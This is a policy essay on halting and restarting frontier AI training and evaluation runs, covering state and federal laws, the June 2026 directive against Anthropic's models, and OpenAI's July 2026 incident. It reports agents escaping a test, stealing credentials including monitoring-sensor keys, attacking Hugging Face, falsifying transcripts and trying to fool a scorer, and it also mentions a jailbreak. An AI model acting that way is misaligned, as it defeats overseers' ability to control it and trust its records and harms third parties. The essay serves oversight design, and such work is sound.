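California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within set deadlines. Under both laws, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it covers activity inside a laboratory,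 but only by requiring information about it.

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and New York's to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Perez points out that neither law gives the receiving office authority to interrupt the model or ensures that the office has the technical knowledge to do so. An official who learned that an agent was evading its monitors could ask the company to stop the run, but would need another law to compel it.

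Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, groups it with California's and New York's as laws that a proposed federal statute would replace. Perez did not include it in his forty instruments, so his conclusion that no American AI law grants the power to halt a running system may not hold for Illinois.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, explicitly covered training. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the model and all derivatives under their control, and to describe beforehand when they would do so. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

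### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used export controls to restrict two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Perez identifies the Commerce Department as the sender. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

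Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. It had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. No tester had yet found a method that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards, and the company doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

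Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If officials applied that standard to everyone, it wrote, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and outsiders cannot weigh it against the government's evidence because the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

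CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The order was aimed at only some users, but Anthropic's records did not let it separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. With such controls, the same order would have had a much narrower effect.

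The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the technique officials had seen. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after 19 days.

The order stopped people from using finished models. It did not direct Anthropic to halt any training or evaluation, although it would have kept foreign employees from working with these two models. It shows that the US government can make a company withdraw a model within hours, but export controls would barely apply to a research run with no foreign users or staff.

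### Federal bills

Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the breach and an episode in June, when, it says, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

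As drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

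The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

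The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data recorded about its operation. It would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would verify that it had. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order.

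The bill would fill some of the gaps that Perez found, but it probably would not cover most experiments. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could reply that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument might work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, but it is much weaker for the prototype, because the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others. The secretary could also use the power only after an incident had occurred, even if one was expected.

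As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could reach further into a laboratory. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That would allow a stop before any harm or release. But the word "imminent" could cause the same trouble as "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold, and an official would need evidence from inside the company to prove that a risk was imminent. In September the bill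 was with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in November: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. Of these, the speed limit would give government a say over work inside a laboratory. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

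In the terms used for AI runs, the wait is a hold, and the agency would decide when it ends. It resembles the FDA's 30-day review more than the Kill Switch Act's emergency order, because the government would act before the risky work began. One large difference is that a trial can start if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, so an overworked agency may let a dangerous one through. Amodei's wait would have the same weakness if the agency had to object before day 90. A law could instead require the agency's approval, but then a slow agency could delay safe research indefinitely.

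Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the weak point is the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects rules written for companies with many lawyers to protect those companies from newcomers.

The June directive partly supports his first objection, because officials removed a widely used product without publishing their grounds, and the company had no clear statutory procedure for contesting the decision. But existing research law shows how to limit such a power. An identifiable official issues a clinical hold and must give the sponsor written reasons. The Kill Switch Act would add a report to Congress and court review, though the court might not rule until after a short run would have ended anyway. His second objection is harder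 to answer with procedure. Exempting small companies would protect newcomers from the cost of the rules, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, worries more that the regulator would be too easy to satisfy. He supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would carry them out and decide whether an assessment was good enough. He thinks a company could game the reports if it wanted to, and he accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one.

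An agency with poor information could stop harmless work or fail to extend a waiting period when it should. The FDA reduces that risk by treating missing information as grounds for a hold. An AI agency could likewise extend the waiting period whenever a company failed to hand over logs or test results the agency had requested.

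## Carrying out a halt and recording it

An order to halt takes effect only when engineers carry it out, which can take longer than the decision itself. On July 19, 2026, an alert exposed OpenAI's rogue agents at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine and created an administrator account. Ten days later, the company found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family of models.

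### The order of work

A laboratory can write the halting sequence before a run starts, along with the stop conditions. For a run with many agents, it would go roughly like this:

1. Suspend the jobs and the model's inference, and block new launches. Many schedulers assume that a job which ends unexpectedly has crashed, and restart it.
2. Withdraw the agents' passwords, tokens and network access, including any keys that could issue new tokens.
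3. Save the checkpoints, the logs and the contents of memory in storage that the agents could never write to. Switch off any routine that deletes old files.
4. Look for copies of the model, background programs, scheduled tasks, new accounts, and files that agents left on other machines.
5. Confirm from outside the run that activity has ceased, using network traffic and chip usage as well as the scheduler's own list of jobs.

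Agents that share a model usually get their output from the same inference service, so suspending that service stops all of them from deciding anything new. Programs they have already launched can keep running, which is why the fourth step is separate from the first.

The order of steps can depend on the danger. If an agent is reaching somebody else's systems, engineers should cut the network first, since that takes seconds and covers every program in the run. If it is operating laboratory equipment or is halfway through moving a customer's files, a sudden cut could itself do damage, so the laboratory needs to have worked out in advance a safe state in which to stop the run.

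OpenAI had to work out many of the steps of its July halt as it went along. In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six groups of programs that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all launches of ExploitGym and temporarily denied all outbound network access to jobs in that research environment. When it published its report in August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task.

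Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the agents in a run should not be able to reach the system that stops the run or the system that monitors it. On July 19, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### What an abrupt stop can destroy or leave running

Ending a program erases what it held in memory. For an agent, that may include commands it had prepared but not yet run. For a training job, it includes every change to the weights since the last checkpoint, so the version of the model that misbehaved may no longer exist when investigators want to test it.

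*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a standard guide for computer investigators, advises collecting the shortest-lived evidence first and not shutting a machine down until collection is finished. It also warns that disconnecting a machine can trigger a program that wipes the evidence when the connection drops. That advice was written for a machine that an intruder has already left or is using slowly, whereas five hundred agents can do a great deal while somebody copies memory.

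Suspending a program stops it from acting but keeps its state in memory, where engineers can copy it before ending the program. Laboratories that run each agent in a virtual machine can usually suspend an agent with one command. If the suspension fails and outsiders are at risk, engineers should end the program even if they lose its state. They should then record what they lost, because a later reader may otherwise mistake the gap for concealment.

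On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account that the agents were using at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, which is how the two companies discovered they were probably investigating the same incident. If the responders had deleted the files to clean up quickly, they might have taken longer to learn whom their agents had attacked.

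An abrupt stop can also leave programs running elsewhere. Agents had installed a script on Hugging Face's servers, and it checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting every agent at OpenAI would have cut off the commands, but the script could have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it.

Stolen keys stay usable even longer. On July 13, agents took the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrator passes. Six days later, agents from a different model found the key material where earlier agents had left it and made a new pass. Responders had to find out that the key itself had been stolen and replace it, because cancelling the old passes would not have stopped agents from making new ones.

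Perez would legally require a working stop mechanism at every site where somebody can interrupt an agent. This would help with machines that the laboratory or its suppliers control, but such a requirement could not have given OpenAI a way to stop an agent on Hugging Face's servers. To complete a halt on servers like those, the laboratory has to telephone the company that runs them, so it needs to know whom to call.

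The laboratory may also find that it holds someone else's files. OpenAI's agents, for example, downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Such files are evidence, but they still belong to the victim, so engineers should seal them, list them in the record and agree with the victim on when to delete them.

### The halt record

A halt record should let someone who was not there work out what the people on duty knew, what they decided and whether the run actually stopped. It needs at least nine fields. The table shows them filled in for the invented run on the eighth day, when all 500 agents are working.

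| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The unauthorised-action condition on the stop sheet. Agent 317 used a maintenance account outside the permitted list. |
| Data seen | The alert, agent 317's last 200 tool calls, and the package server's access log. Network logs for the other agents arrived at 02:50, after the decision. |
| Times (UTC) | Alert 02:10; page 02:12; pause ordered 02:42; last process confirmed stopped 02:57. |
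| Decision-maker | Security lead on call, as the stop sheet provides. |
| Dissent | The run leader thought the account was left over from setup, and wanted to pause only the 40 agents working on the same task. |
| Scope | All 500 agents, the training job, and all inference with this model. |
| Exemptions | Monitors and log storage. Also an evaluation of another model on the same machines, because it shares no accounts with this run. |
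| Evidence preserved | Checkpoint saved at 02:44; memory of agent 317 and the 40 others; all network logs. Lost: memory of the remaining 459 agents. |
| Parties told | Head of research, 02:45; team that owns the package server, 03:05; embedded evaluator, 03:20. No outside organisation known to be affected at 03:20. |

The recorded times let a reader check whether the halt followed its rule. The stop sheet allows thirty minutes to show that an alert is false. The security lead ordered the pause at 02:42, which was two minutes late if the thirty minutes began with the alert, but on time if they began with the page. The difference hardly matters here, but the laboratory should decide which starting point it uses before two minutes matter in another case.

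An action on the stop sheet was a complete step, such as editing a file and testing the change. If each takes about eight tool calls, an agent makes four calls a minute and 500 agents make 2,000. The 47 minutes from the alert to the last confirmed stop therefore allow up to 94,000 calls:

- 4,000 before anyone received the page;
- 60,000 during the discussion;
- 30,000 after the order.

Almost a third of the possible calls come from the fifteen minutes it took to carry out the halt after the decision was made, though most people reviewing it would probably argue about the half-hour discussion. OpenAI's Control Room reportedly stops a job within 35 seconds, which would cut those 30,000 calls to about 1,200. The true total should be lower than 94,000, since many agents would have stopped before the last one did. Once somebody has counted the logged calls, that count should replace the estimate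 in the record.

"Data seen" must include only what people had seen at the time. Suppose network logs arrived at 02:50, and a reader assumes that the security lead had them at 02:42. That reader will think the halt was foolish if the logs show that agent 317 was harmless, or give the lead too much credit if they show an attack. Later findings belong in a dated addition that leaves the original entry unchanged.

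Companies are likely to leave dissent out of the record because it can embarrass whoever turns out to be wrong, but it is valuable for the same reason. If OpenAI had published a record of its decision on June 27 not to stop the ExploitGym run, outsiders could see whether anyone on call had argued for stopping. They would then know whether the company needed better detection or a better way to settle disagreements.

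A decision not to halt deserves a record too, though that record could be shorter. Otherwise a laboratory's files will contain only the alarms somebody acted on, and nobody can learn from the ones people dismissed.

### How clinical trials record a stop

Several organisations each keep part of a clinical trial's record. The data monitoring committee, for example, keeps the minutes of its meetings. Anderson and colleagues' account of the hormone trial gives the figures behind the decisive analysis, so a reader can check that the result had crossed the stopping limit. No AI laboratory has published a comparable account of a halt.

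Sponsors also notify people outside the trial. If an American sponsor finds that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the trials concerned within five working days and notify the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has taken part. In the European Union, a sponsor must notify the authorities of a temporary halt or an early end within 15 days and give its reasons, whether or not they involve safety.

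The public part of the record is the trial's registry entry. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, labels a trial that stopped early "suspended" if it may start again, "terminated" if it won't, and "withdrawn" if it stopped before enrolling anyone. These labels correspond closely to a pause, a permanent halt and a hold that nobody lifted. The sponsor adds a reason of up to 250 characters and normally has 30 days to update the status. Earlier versions of the entry remain public, so anyone can see if the reason changes.

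*Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) examined how sponsors recorded the reason for stopping 905 terminated trials. Sponsors attributed 193 of the terminations (21 per cent) to data from the trial, such as signs that the treatment worked or was toxic. They gave other reasons for 619, most often that too few patients had enrolled, and specified no reason for the remaining 93, about one in ten.

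All 905 trials had posted results, so their sponsors were already more forthcoming than some. Even a completed reason field may explain very little. "Sponsor decision" fills the field without explaining the decision, and OpenAI's explanation for pausing its long-running model, "due to incidents like these", would also fill it.

The registry is useful because sponsors generally have to register a trial around the time it begins. If updates on a trial then stop, people can ask what happened to it. AI laboratories do not register their runs, so if one stops without an announcement, outsiders have no unfinished entry to notice. A register of hazardous runs could start with perhaps only a code number, a start date and a final status for each run, and still show how many had ended early.

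### Making a record checkable

A laboratory that writes its own halt record could later alter it. Four techniques make this harder, and all are already established outside AI.

The first is a log to which people can add entries but from which they cannot remove any unnoticed. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. In a linked log, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

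hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Changing the third entry changes the third fingerprint and every one after it. A laboratory that controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the protection depends on somebody outside the laboratory holding a recent fingerprint. Since 2013, the Certificate Transparency system has used a branching version of this method to publish the certificates that identify websites, and major browsers now reject certificates missing from its logs.

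An outside service creates a trusted timestamp by signing a file's fingerprint together with the current time. It doesn't need to see the file itself. Surety, an early timestamping company, began printing fingerprints in the notices of the *New York Times* in 1995, so anyone backdating a document would have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries.

Outside custody, in which somebody else keeps a copy, is simpler. After a serious air accident in the United States, the operator must preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders until federal investigators take charge of them. For AI, Perez similarly proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence on which a stop depends.

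In hardware attestation, a protected part of a computer's chip measures the software as it starts and signs the measurement with a key that the machine's owner cannot extract. Cloud companies sell this to customers who don't want the companies' own staff reading their data. Apple uses it for the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones, and the phones send data only to servers whose software is on a public list.

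| Technique | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Linked log | Nobody changed or removed an entry after an outsider received a later fingerprint | That the entries were true, or that staff logged everything |
| Trusted timestamp | A file existed by a certain time | When the events in it happened, or that no rival version exists |
| Outside custody | The laboratory did not alter the copy after handing it over | That it handed over everything |
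| Hardware attestation | A particular machine started particular software | What any other machine was running |

If the laboratory stamped the entry for the security lead's 02:42 order at 02:43, nobody could have invented that entry the next morning. If the embedded evaluator received the latest fingerprint at 03:20, the evaluator could detect any later deletion of the run leader's dissent. Neither the stamp nor the fingerprint would help if the lead had never recorded the dissent.

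An agent may write part of the log, and its entries may be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, always on a small scale. For example, a transcript could show one command where the agent had run another. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the one METR received, but neither report explains the difference. A linked log would have preserved the false commands unchanged. The remedy is to use a recorder outside the agent's sandbox to log what the machine executed, and to compare that log with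 the transcript.

None of the four techniques can prove that no other run continued. A laboratory could attest that 5,000 machines were idle while the same model ran on another machine, or on chips the laboratory had rented abroad. Ruling that out would require a complete list of the machines that could run the model and a way to check them.

Researchers have proposed ways to verify a halt, but no laboratory has publicly used one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could compare a sample of chips with the owner's declared runs. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of the chips on a list, inspectors who checked 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This method would not detect a run that used only unlisted chips.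 The independent verifier that Lu proposes has the same limit, because it can inspect only what it has been told to inspect.

For now, the best evidence that nothing else is running probably comes from engineers, who notice when a model that is supposed to be idle still answers. Outsiders learn this only if engineers can safely talk to an evaluator, and OpenAI's present terms restrict those conversations.

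### The breach reports as halt records

The Hugging Face breach has the fullest public record of any halt in AI so far. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on July 21 in a short post, and later added dated updates instead of rewriting the text. Hugging Face published a technical account on July 29. OpenAI's technical report and the METR investigation followed on August 26.

OpenAI's report describes the attack in detail. Its timeline has about 70 entries, most timed to the minute, but only about half a dozen describe what OpenAI or its monitoring did. The June 27 alert appears in the text but not in the timeline.

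The report fills in some of the nine fields well. It gives the trigger for the July 19 halt, the systems that responders shut off, and much of the evidence they preserved. It does not identify the person who ordered the halt, even by role, and it mentions no disagreement. It gives the minute when responders began to stop the runs but not when the last one ended.

Some entries are unclear. One records that programs and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on July 19, but not who deleted them. Responders began stopping the runs 26 minutes later. If the agents deleted them, they may have been destroying evidence. If staff did, the halt began earlier than OpenAI says. It is also unclear when the halt ended. By July 23 staff had reported that every job involving the model family was shut down, yet OpenAI writes that it stopped all training and inference related to the main model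 on July 25. Perhaps the earlier report was wrong, or the two dates cover different work.

OpenAI left out raw material as well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, any code, or any of the real messages its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account is shorter but gives outsiders more to check, because it includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

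METR's report supplies some of the missing information. The team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. When it pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more and invited it back twice, extending a planned two-day visit to six days.

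But METR was investigating the agents' behaviour, and its scope did not include OpenAI's response or checking the claims in OpenAI's report, which the team did not see before publication. OpenAI set the dates to be covered and could redact anything not already public. METR handled this well by stating at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

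In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, warns that the AI models that helped his team read the transcripts were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Whoever compiles a halt record should therefore label an agent's explanation of its actions as testimony from an interested party.

METR does not know why a large fraction of the agents in two batches stopped at the same time early on July 12, in the middle of the attack. The batches had started at different times, so they should have stopped at different times if each agent had used up its allotted time. A crash, a shared budget limit or an engineer clearing space for other work could all explain the stop. It was probably not a response to the attack, which OpenAI did not notice for another week. An ordinary log of why jobs ended should show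 the cause.

In August, 31 members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. OpenAI replied on September 2 with a letter that Reuters reviewed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* reports that the letter described new safeguards but did not include a log of the hack. Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning".

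A week later Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked the company to answer 16 questions and provide records of how it had handled rogue AI activity, both by October 1. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the criticism by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report.

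OpenAI had some good reasons not to publish raw logs, which would have contained working attacks, stolen passwords and Hugging Face's private data. Those were weaker reasons for withholding the logs from Congress, which could have sent cleared staff to read them on OpenAI's premises. They did not justify withholding hashes of the preserved logs. If OpenAI had published the hashes on July 21, they would have revealed nothing about the logs' contents, and any investigator who obtained the logs later could have confirmed that nobody had edited them since.

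### When a halt must be reported

After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. Federal law did not require it, but California's SB 53 requires reports for a short list of events only.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The listed incidents all involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm, except for a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The law applies even if the model has not been released.

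The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for a first report according to the harm. They run from the time when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

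The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A precautionary halt does not trigger either set of duties. The invented laboratory paused 500 agents because one of them used the wrong account, and if its investigation finds nothing else, it has nothing to report. But suppose the laboratory finds in the logs that agent 317 had been disguising its actions from the monitor for a week. It would then have to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and California's 15-day reporting period would run from the discovery. A company's lawyers might want the halt record to be vague partly because it establishes that date.

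It is hard to say whether the breach itself had to be reported. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25 and a 15-day deadline on August 4. A cyberattack on another company seems to fit the European category, but the code might not cover an unreleased research prototype. In California, the answer would depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer. They tried to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI found "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers. A company could reasonably argue either side. OpenAI's technical report mentions no filing with the authorities in California or Brussels, but California exempts such filings from its public records law, so OpenAI could have filed one there without outsiders knowing.

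Under its governance framework, OpenAI commits to reporting incidents "within the required deadlines" once it has decided that they are reportable. An internal retrospective is optional, and OpenAI "may" conduct one if it is needed to document what the company learned. A halt that falls outside the legal definitions of a reportable incident could therefore receive no formal review, even inside the company.

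Lawmakers could require a notice of every safety halt, as the European trial rules do. One objection is that companies would halt less often if each halt brought questions from a regulator. Confidential reporting, as used in aviation, could partly address this. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and controllers to report near misses, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI could collect the nine fields within 15 days, keep them confidential, and publish only the number of halts and their general causes. It would at least show whether a laboratory that announces no halts has had any.

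## Deciding whether to restart

Once a run has stopped and the record is complete, the laboratory has to decide whether to restart it. A rule for stopping does not settle this. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule, for example, covers when staff should pause a run but not what they must show before it continues.

### Why a restart needs its own rule

The pressure to restart grows as a halt goes on. The daily cost of unused chips stays about the same, but deadlines get closer, competitors move ahead and people's memory of the incident fades. Research leaders and executives feel this pressure most, and they usually also judge whether the repair is good enough.

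According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common safety standards. It added that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already called on OpenAI's behalf for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Restarts need shared standards at least as much, because a company that resumes early puts pressure on every company still waiting to do the same.

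A company can also change its restart conditions during a halt. In August, when many of OpenAI's Astra workloads were idle, Axios reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI did this to end a halt sooner. But outsiders could rule out that motive more easily if a company committed to its restart conditions before the halt, or at least before anyone tested the repair.

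### How the FDA lifts a clinical hold

The FDA explains its objections in a letter to the trial's sponsor. The sponsor replies with a "complete response", which must address every issue in the letter, and the agency then has 30 days to answer in writing. The trial stays stopped until the FDA gives permission, even if the agency misses its deadline, whereas a new trial may begin if the FDA doesn't object in time.

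The agency can also lift a hold in part. It might let a trial continue at a low dose, or in adults but not children, while it waits for evidence about the rest. If every study under one application stays on hold for a year, the FDA can declare the application inactive.

IGNITE DMD, a trial of a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, went through two full holds. Solid Biosciences' treatment used huge numbers of virus shells to carry a gene into the patient's muscles. In March 2018 the FDA halted the trial after the first patient was hospitalized with an immune reaction. It lifted the hold in June, after the company added closer monitoring and changed the drugs for controlling such a reaction.

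In November 2019 another patient had a severe immune reaction that injured his kidneys and affected his heart and lungs. He recovered, but the FDA halted the trial again. The agency found Solid's first response inadequate and asked for more information about manufacturing and updated results from everyone treated. It lifted the second hold on October 1, 2020, almost eleven months after the hold began. By then Solid had removed most of the empty virus shells from the product, so each patient would receive less virus. Doctors would also give patients drugs beforehand to block the immune reaction, and the next two patients could weigh no more than 18 kilograms, because heavier patients need a larger dose.

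The 2018 changes mostly helped doctors respond to a reaction, while the 2020 changes also reduced a likely cause. An AI laboratory could repeat the 2018 mistake by restarting a run with better monitoring but no explanation of why the model misbehaved.

### OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases

On September 28, 2026, three days before its pause ended, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning. The guidelines apply to continuing a run as well as starting one, so they are the closest thing to a general restart rule that the company has published.

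A case for restarting has to show that training does not reward the model for misbehaving. The team checks the tasks and the scoring programs for flaws that a model could exploit. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. The case must also show that the model can't escape its sandbox or the infrastructure behind it. The evidence includes the results of having checkpoints from frontier runs attack those systems. Monitoring has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

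*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of the review. Another staff member looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a written dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors must get enough access to check it.

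Giving every reviewer a veto makes a mistaken restart less likely but delays more good ones. If three reviewers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of approving a case that should fail, all three will approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. If each also has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a sound case, about half of all sound cases will fail at the first review. The first figure is too low for OpenAI, because the reviewers read the same document and two of the three named posts are in research, so their errors are not independent. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

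The guidelines also require OpenAI to immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate an approved case, such as a new security flaw. This is stricter than the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which lets the company re-evaluate an assessment when new data appears, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

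Outsiders have no way to hold OpenAI to any of this yet. The company described the guidelines as current best practices that it was still putting into effect, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines don't cover deployment. By November 18, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but no completed safety case is public, including for the October 1 restart. It also isn't publicly known whether a reviewer has ever used the veto, or whether the chief executive could overrule one.

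The embedded evaluators may provide some check. OpenAI describes their work as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo will assess, including that training did not give models an incentive for subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo could publish evidence against a claim, but it can't veto a restart.

### A short safety case for the invented run

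The invented run stopped on day 8 after agent 317 used a maintenance account. One part of the case for restarting it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent in the restarted run can use an account outside the permitted list. |
| Evidence | Agent 317 found the password in a setup file. Staff have deleted the account and the file, and a search of every sandbox found no other passwords. The team also ran the model 1,000 times on the same task with instructions to find another account, and it never succeeded. |
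| Dissent | Other agents may have read the password before the halt. The memory of 459 of them is lost. |
| Team's answer | The account no longer exists, so the password is useless. |
| Finding that would defeat the claim | A login from any account outside the list, or evidence that agent 317 got the password somewhere else. |
| If that happens | Pause all agents and withdraw approval. |

The team's answer is incomplete. Before staff deleted the maintenance account, an agent could have used it to create another, as agents did at OpenAI in July. Reviewers should ask for a check of every account created since the run began.

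Even if the 1,000 clean attempts were independent, they would show only with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The run has about 77,000 attempts left, so a rate just under that limit would allow more than 200 break-ins. Agents doing ordinary work should break in less often than agents told to try, but nobody knows how much less. The case for restarting therefore depends mainly on the deletion of the account and the search for other passwords.

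### The main objection to safety cases

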